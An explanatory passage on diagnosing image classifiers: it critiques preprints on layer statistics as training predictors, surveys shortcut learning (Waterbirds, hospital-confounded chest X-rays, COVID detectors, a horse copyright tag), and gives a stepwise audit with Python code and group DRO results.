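B adds up, over all pictures, the squared distance from the picture's class mean to the overall mean. W adds up the squared distance from each picture's activation to its class mean. If two cats have activations of 1 and 3 and two dogs have 5 and 7, the class means are 2 and 6 and the overall mean is 4. B is 16 and W is 4, so the separation is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. With k classes and n pictures, activations unrelated to the class have a separation of about (k − 1)/(n − 1) on average. That is 0.01 for the code above, but 0.10 for 100 classes and 1,000 pictures.

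Classes should be most separated near the output. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) starts from earlier findings that the activations just before the final layer cluster by class, an effect called neural collapse. Some classes can also separate in earlier layers than others. Raghu and colleagues found that in an ImageNet ResNet, sensitivity to fire trucks appeared in earlier layers than sensitivity to four dog breeds.

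None of these numbers shows whether a change helped. *LCA*, by Lan, Liu and colleagues, divides each change in the loss among the individual weights, essentially by multiplying the slope of the loss with respect to each weight by that weight's movement, over many small steps. Adding up the results for a layer shows how much its movement lowered the loss.

### Can layer statistics predict the result?

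Two preprints from 2026 suggest that numbers like these could reveal something the usual curves don't. In *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, La Quang, Ugail and colleagues (2026) trained nine networks once each, six on CIFAR-10 (three ResNets, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and a pretrained vision transformer) and three on CIFAR-100 (two ResNets and VGG-16). After every epoch, they recorded the mean activation of four layers. From these series they computed an "integration" score, which measures how persistent the fluctuations are, and a "metastability" score, which measures how much the synchrony between layers varies, and combined the two into a stability index.

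In DenseNet-121, the index became steady at epoch 15, seven epochs before accuracy levelled off, but a slightly stricter threshold gives epoch 24, two epochs after. ResNet-18 never reached the main threshold, and the transformer reached it nine epochs after its accuracy had nearly peaked. The preprint lists a plateau for five networks trained from scratch, and in each the plateau came three epochs before the end of the run, so almost any earlier event would have seemed to predict it. The index also uses the minimum and maximum of each score over the whole run, so nobody could have computed it at epoch 15.

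The integration score averaged at least 0.83 in every CIFAR-10 run and at most 0.30 in every CIFAR-100 run. La Quang and colleagues link this to the difficulty of the task. Architecture or training length could also explain the difference, because no architecture was trained on both datasets, and the CIFAR-100 runs lasted 55 to 58 epochs, compared with 25 to 38 for CIFAR-10. The result also depends on how the score is defined. The score rises as a network gets closer to a target value taken from brain recordings, and when the target was lowered, the CIFAR-100 runs scored higher than the CIFAR-10 runs.

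Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, fine-tuned pretrained ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers in 75 runs. The study measured class separation in four blocks every five epochs, and counted a "phase transition" whenever any block changed by more than 5% of its starting value. Runs with more transitions tended to have lower test accuracy:

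| Test set | Runs | Correlation with accuracy | After controlling for architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | −0.84 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | −0.87 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 15 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C (damaged images) | 15 | −0.19 | −0.24 |

The large correlations mostly reflect differences between the architectures. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 averaged 0.7 transitions and 85.5% accuracy, while ResNet-101 averaged 8.7 and 74.0%. None of the values in the last column is statistically significant. Jithendrakumar emphasises a weaker control that treats the effect of depth as linear, which leaves a significant correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-100. However, accuracy there fell by 7.6 points from 18 to 50 layers and by only 2.9 from 50 to 101, while the average number of transitions rose from 0.8 to 7.8 and then stayed at 7.8. The remaining correlation may simply reflect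 this nonlinear effect of depth.

The method also counts gradual changes as transitions. If separation rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.40 over ten measurements, each step of 0.02 is 10% of the starting value, so the method counts ten transitions.

Neither preprint shows that its measure predicts anything that validation accuracy doesn't. Jithendrakumar compares the count with six other signals, but validation accuracy partway through training isn't one of them, and the full count is available only after the run ends. A fair test would be to train one architecture with many seeds, record the layer statistics and validation accuracy at epoch 10, and check on new runs whether adding the statistics to validation accuracy improves a forecast of the final accuracy. For early stopping, La Quang and colleagues call for several seeds, a threshold fixed in advance and a comparison with ordinary patience-based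 stopping.

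## Finding a network that is right for the wrong reason

Even a perfect forecast of validation accuracy wouldn't show which cues in the pictures the network uses. It may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Relying on a shortcut is also known as the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes Hans as a horse that seemed to understand human language but had learned to respond to his questioners' subtle facial expressions, and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

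### A network that uses only the background

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the photographs, the background matches the bird, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. The validation set is a random sample of the same photographs, with 500 birds of each kind. A network that ignores the bird and uses only the background gets these results:

| Bird | Background | Images | Correct |
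|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 475 | 475 |
| Waterbird | Land | 25 | 0 |
| Landbird | Land | 475 | 475 |
| Landbird | Water | 25 | 0 |

Its validation accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy on the 50 mismatched images is 0%. On a set with equal numbers of matched and mismatched images, it would score 50%, no better than guessing. In general, if s is the share of matched images, a the accuracy on them and m the accuracy on mismatched ones:

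accuracy = s · a + (1 − s) · m

If 5% of the validation images show birds on mismatched backgrounds, a network that gets all of these wrong and every other image right has a validation accuracy of 95%. A network that recognises 95% of the birds on any background has the same validation accuracy. Improving the first network's accuracy on mismatched images from 0% to 60% would raise its validation accuracy by only 3 points.

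The validation loss doesn't distinguish the two networks either. It is 0.20 for both if each gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95. The training images have the same mix of backgrounds as the validation images, so the background network's training and validation curves can fall smoothly to 0.20 and stay together, as in a healthy run. On the balanced set, the background network's loss would be 1.52.

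The feature-map grid can look just as healthy. For a photograph of a gull on the sea, the early panels show the outlines of the gull and the waves, as an untrained network's panels might. Later panels show textures such as ripples, and the deepest are coarse and sparse. A deep channel that responds to water is bright around the gull, and the bright area may cover the gull too because the channel has a large receptive field. Another channel may respond to beaks even though its weight in the final layer is close to zero.

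Exemplar images can be misleading too. In this dataset, 95% of the photographs with water show a waterbird, so the chance that all nine exemplars of a water channel show one is about 0.95⁹, or 63%. Someone might reasonably name it a waterbird channel. Testing it on a photograph of an empty lake would expose the mistake, because the channel would still respond to the water.

### What real networks do with these birds

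Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset like this, called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. In the training set, the background matches the bird 95% of the time, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough mismatched images to measure a network's accuracy on them.

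The table shows results for a pretrained ResNet-50 with ordinary training. The average test accuracy weights the four groups by their shares of the training set, so it estimates the accuracy on a random sample of the original data.

| Training | Training accuracy | Average test accuracy | Test accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 epochs, standard weight penalty | 100% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
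| Strong weight penalty | 97.6% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| One epoch | 86.2% | 93.8% | 6.7% |

After one epoch, the network behaves much like the imaginary one that uses only the background. The fully trained network does much better on the worst group, so it must use the birds to some extent.

The strong penalty leaves accuracy on the worst group only about a third as high, even though it narrows the gap between training and average test accuracy from 2.7 to 1.9 points, which usually counts as an improvement. Splitting the training curve by group wouldn't have revealed the problem in the 300-epoch run, because the network classified every training group correctly. It had probably memorised many of the 56 waterbirds on land, as networks can memorise random labels.

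The size of the effect varies between experiments. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ordinary training reached 98.1% accuracy with the groups in their training proportions, 88.1% with the groups weighted equally, and 70.7% on the worst group.

Accuracy by group can also be misleading if the groups are badly defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points to a known error in Waterbirds, where three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. It also tested existing methods after changing the mix of species within the minority group. Most did notably worse on their worst group, and accuracy dropped by about 34.7% for one of them. A good result for "waterbirds on land" may therefore apply only to the species in the test set.

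### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they come from

Hospitals use different equipment and see different patients, so a network can use the hospital as a shortcut. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

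The AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so chance is 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave 0.861. When tested on each hospital's images separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

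To test this explanation, they built five sets of 20,000 patients in which 5% had pneumonia overall, but the two hospitals' shares varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

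The more closely the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training set, the better the network scored on new images from the hospitals it trained on. On images from Indiana, it scored best when the hospital did not predict pneumonia at all. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images show pneumonia. The experiment is still strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the training sets differ mainly in how closely the hospital predicts the disease.

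A validation set from the same hospitals has the same shortcut, so the training curves don't reveal the problem. There is also no single obvious mark to remove. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Class activation maps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But on average, 36 of the 49 positions in the last layer were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

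The early COVID-19 detectors had an even stronger shortcut. Their developers often took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated a dataset of this kind and built a second one entirely from one region of Spain. They report AUCs above 0.99 when they tested each network on new images from its own training dataset, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset, so using images from one region didn't solve the problem.

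Heatmaps of important pixels often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. To test whether the markers mattered, the team swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. In the infected patient's image, the logit for COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37, significantly more than after swapping random patches of the same size. But the probability of COVID-19 was still about 0.99, so the marker was only one of several cues.

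Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about equally well in both datasets. If the disease is more common in one sex at both hospitals, a network that uses sex as a cue will do well at both.

### A tag on horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a convolutional network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older method based on statistics of small image patches. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 classes, the two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older method.

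Heatmaps showed that the network used the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier mostly used a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the dataset became a benchmark. Removing the tag from an example image stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but hardly affected the network. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car made the Fisher vector classifier predict "horse".

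The network had its own shortcut, however. It needed square images, so the team had filled the extra space by repeating the edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it. The team had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing. They found the shortcut only after a program grouped similar heatmaps, and then confirmed it by showing that a different kind of padding strongly changed the network's output.

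### Equal validation accuracy, different behaviour

Two networks trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Those networks may behave very differently on other data.

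If the background matched the bird in every photograph, a network that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background could both score 100%. The data would not favor either one, so which network training produces could depend on the random initial weights.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where even the best possible network for the training data would use the shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous. Their judgement may rest on information that isn't in the photograph, so the marks can improve accuracy even for a network that makes perfect use of the lesion's appearance. Fixing that problem takes better data rather than more seeds.

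You can tell the two situations apart by training several networks that differ only in their seed and testing them under changed conditions. If they all get worse by about the same amount, the training data probably reward the shortcut. If three networks with 95% validation accuracy score 10%, 35% and 60% on mismatched images, the training procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues applied this kind of test to systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found underspecification in all of them.

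They describe three kinds of test:

- Accuracy by group, such as waterbirds on land.
- Accuracy on data that differ in a known way, such as X-rays from another hospital.
- Predictions for matched images that differ in one respect, such as an X-ray with and without a swapped marker.

Training runs also vary randomly, so an audit of one network may not apply to the next. DeGrave's team audited hundreds of networks for this reason, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. If the networks differ, you can choose the one that does best on mismatched images, often without losing validation accuracy. Measuring its final performance then requires a fresh set of mismatched images.

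### Can people find a shortcut from pictures?

Heatmaps helped to find the horse tag and the X-ray markers, but these successes don't show how often people miss a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by deliberately adding shortcuts. They gave one class in the training set a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs.

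To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the cue. They classed the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

Heatmaps highlighted the tag in networks that used it, but they also tended to highlight it in normal networks, where it had little effect on the prediction. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. When an image didn't contain the cue, its heatmap gave no clear sign that the network would respond to one.

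They then asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants were told about possible shortcuts and others weren't. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
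|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only people who clearly rejected the faulty network were those who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know what to look for. The table allows a slightly milder reading, because heatmaps lowered the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3 even among people who hadn't been warned. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave normal networks a 3.

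*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation detect an unknown shortcut, and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. A good score still wouldn't show that a person looking at the explanation would notice the shortcut.

Neither the user study nor the heatmap tests included feature-map grids. There is little reason to expect a grid to do better, since a grid, unlike a heatmap, is not specific to the predicted class.

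The successful cases mostly involved visible cues confined to a small area, and experts who were already looking for something suspicious. Even then, heatmaps did not reveal some important cues. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy. They learned only by looking through the X-rays themselves that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored images with inverted colours. Heatmaps are therefore useful for suggesting what shortcuts a network might use, but seeing nothing suspicious in them is weak evidence that it uses none.

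### An order of work

Starting with a suspected cue is usually more efficient than searching pictures for anything odd. In the cats-versus-dogs dataset, for example, the network might use grass as a sign of a dog.

1. **State the suspected cue.** It should be specific enough to test, such as "grass raises the logit". Good candidates come from how people collected the data, including the source, camera, file format, borders and any text in the image.
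2. **Find or make images in which the cue and the label disagree.** Here these are cats on grass and dogs indoors. If there are too few, you can cut animals out of their photographs and paste them onto other backgrounds.
3. **Measure accuracy by group.** Each combination of label and cue is a group.
4. **Change the cue and keep everything else the same.** You can also ablate channels that seem to carry the cue.
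5. **Retrain and repeat the tests.** The new network may have found another shortcut.

For the third step, someone has to mark which validation pictures contain grass. With the marks in a boolean array called `grass`, this code gives the accuracy of each group and its approximate 95% interval:

```python
p = model.predict(x_val, verbose=0)[:, 0]
right = (p > 0.5) == (y_val == 1)
for animal, name in enumerate(("cat", "dog")):
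    for cue in (False, True):
        group = (y_val == animal) & (grass == cue)
        n, acc = group.sum(), right[group].mean()
        margin = 1.96 * np.sqrt(acc * (1 - acc) / n)
        print(name, "grass" if cue else "no grass", n, acc, margin)
```

Here is what the result might look like:

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 285 of 300 (95%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Cats | 22 of 40 (55%) | 414 of 460 (90%) |

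The overall accuracy of 86% looks fine for this task, but the network is more accurate on dogs and less accurate on cats when they are on grass. We would expect this pattern if the network used grass as a sign of a dog. The interval for cats on grass is ±15 points, so more pictures of them would help narrow it.

Cats on grass may also be further from the camera or partly hidden, so the table alone doesn't prove that grass is the cause. The fourth step separates these explanations by putting the same cat on grass and on carpet, at the same size and position. Pasting leaves a visible edge, so the cat should be pasted in both versions. Replacing one carpet with another shows how much the logit changes when the background changes but the cue doesn't. If grass raises the logit much more than a different carpet does, the network uses grass.

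Ablation can then help locate the cue inside the network. If a channel carries the grass cue, setting it to its value on pictures without grass should make the network better at recognising cats on grass and worse at recognising dogs on grass. If accuracy falls for every group of pictures, the channel probably does something else too.

Some cues are too subtle to notice in a few pictures. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes how to check the dataset itself with "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one type of cue. If a detective for image sharpness can separate infected from uninfected patients, a network could use sharpness as a shortcut. This method revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public set of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control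 of Chest Radiographs* describes a more general tool that summarises a large collection and suggests images for manual review. A behaviour that only rare inputs trigger may not show up in the training curves or in the feature maps of ordinary images.

The simplest fix is to collect more images in which the cue and the label don't match, or to remove the cue if it is a tag or a border. Another option is to train with group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues did, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image.

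| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight penalty | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| One epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

Group DRO works best when the network can't fit every training image. Once a network has memorised them all, the loss is close to zero in every group, leaving the method little to improve. On a dataset of celebrity faces, group DRO with standard settings left accuracy on the worst group unchanged at 41.1%, but with a stronger weight penalty it raised that accuracy to 86.7%.
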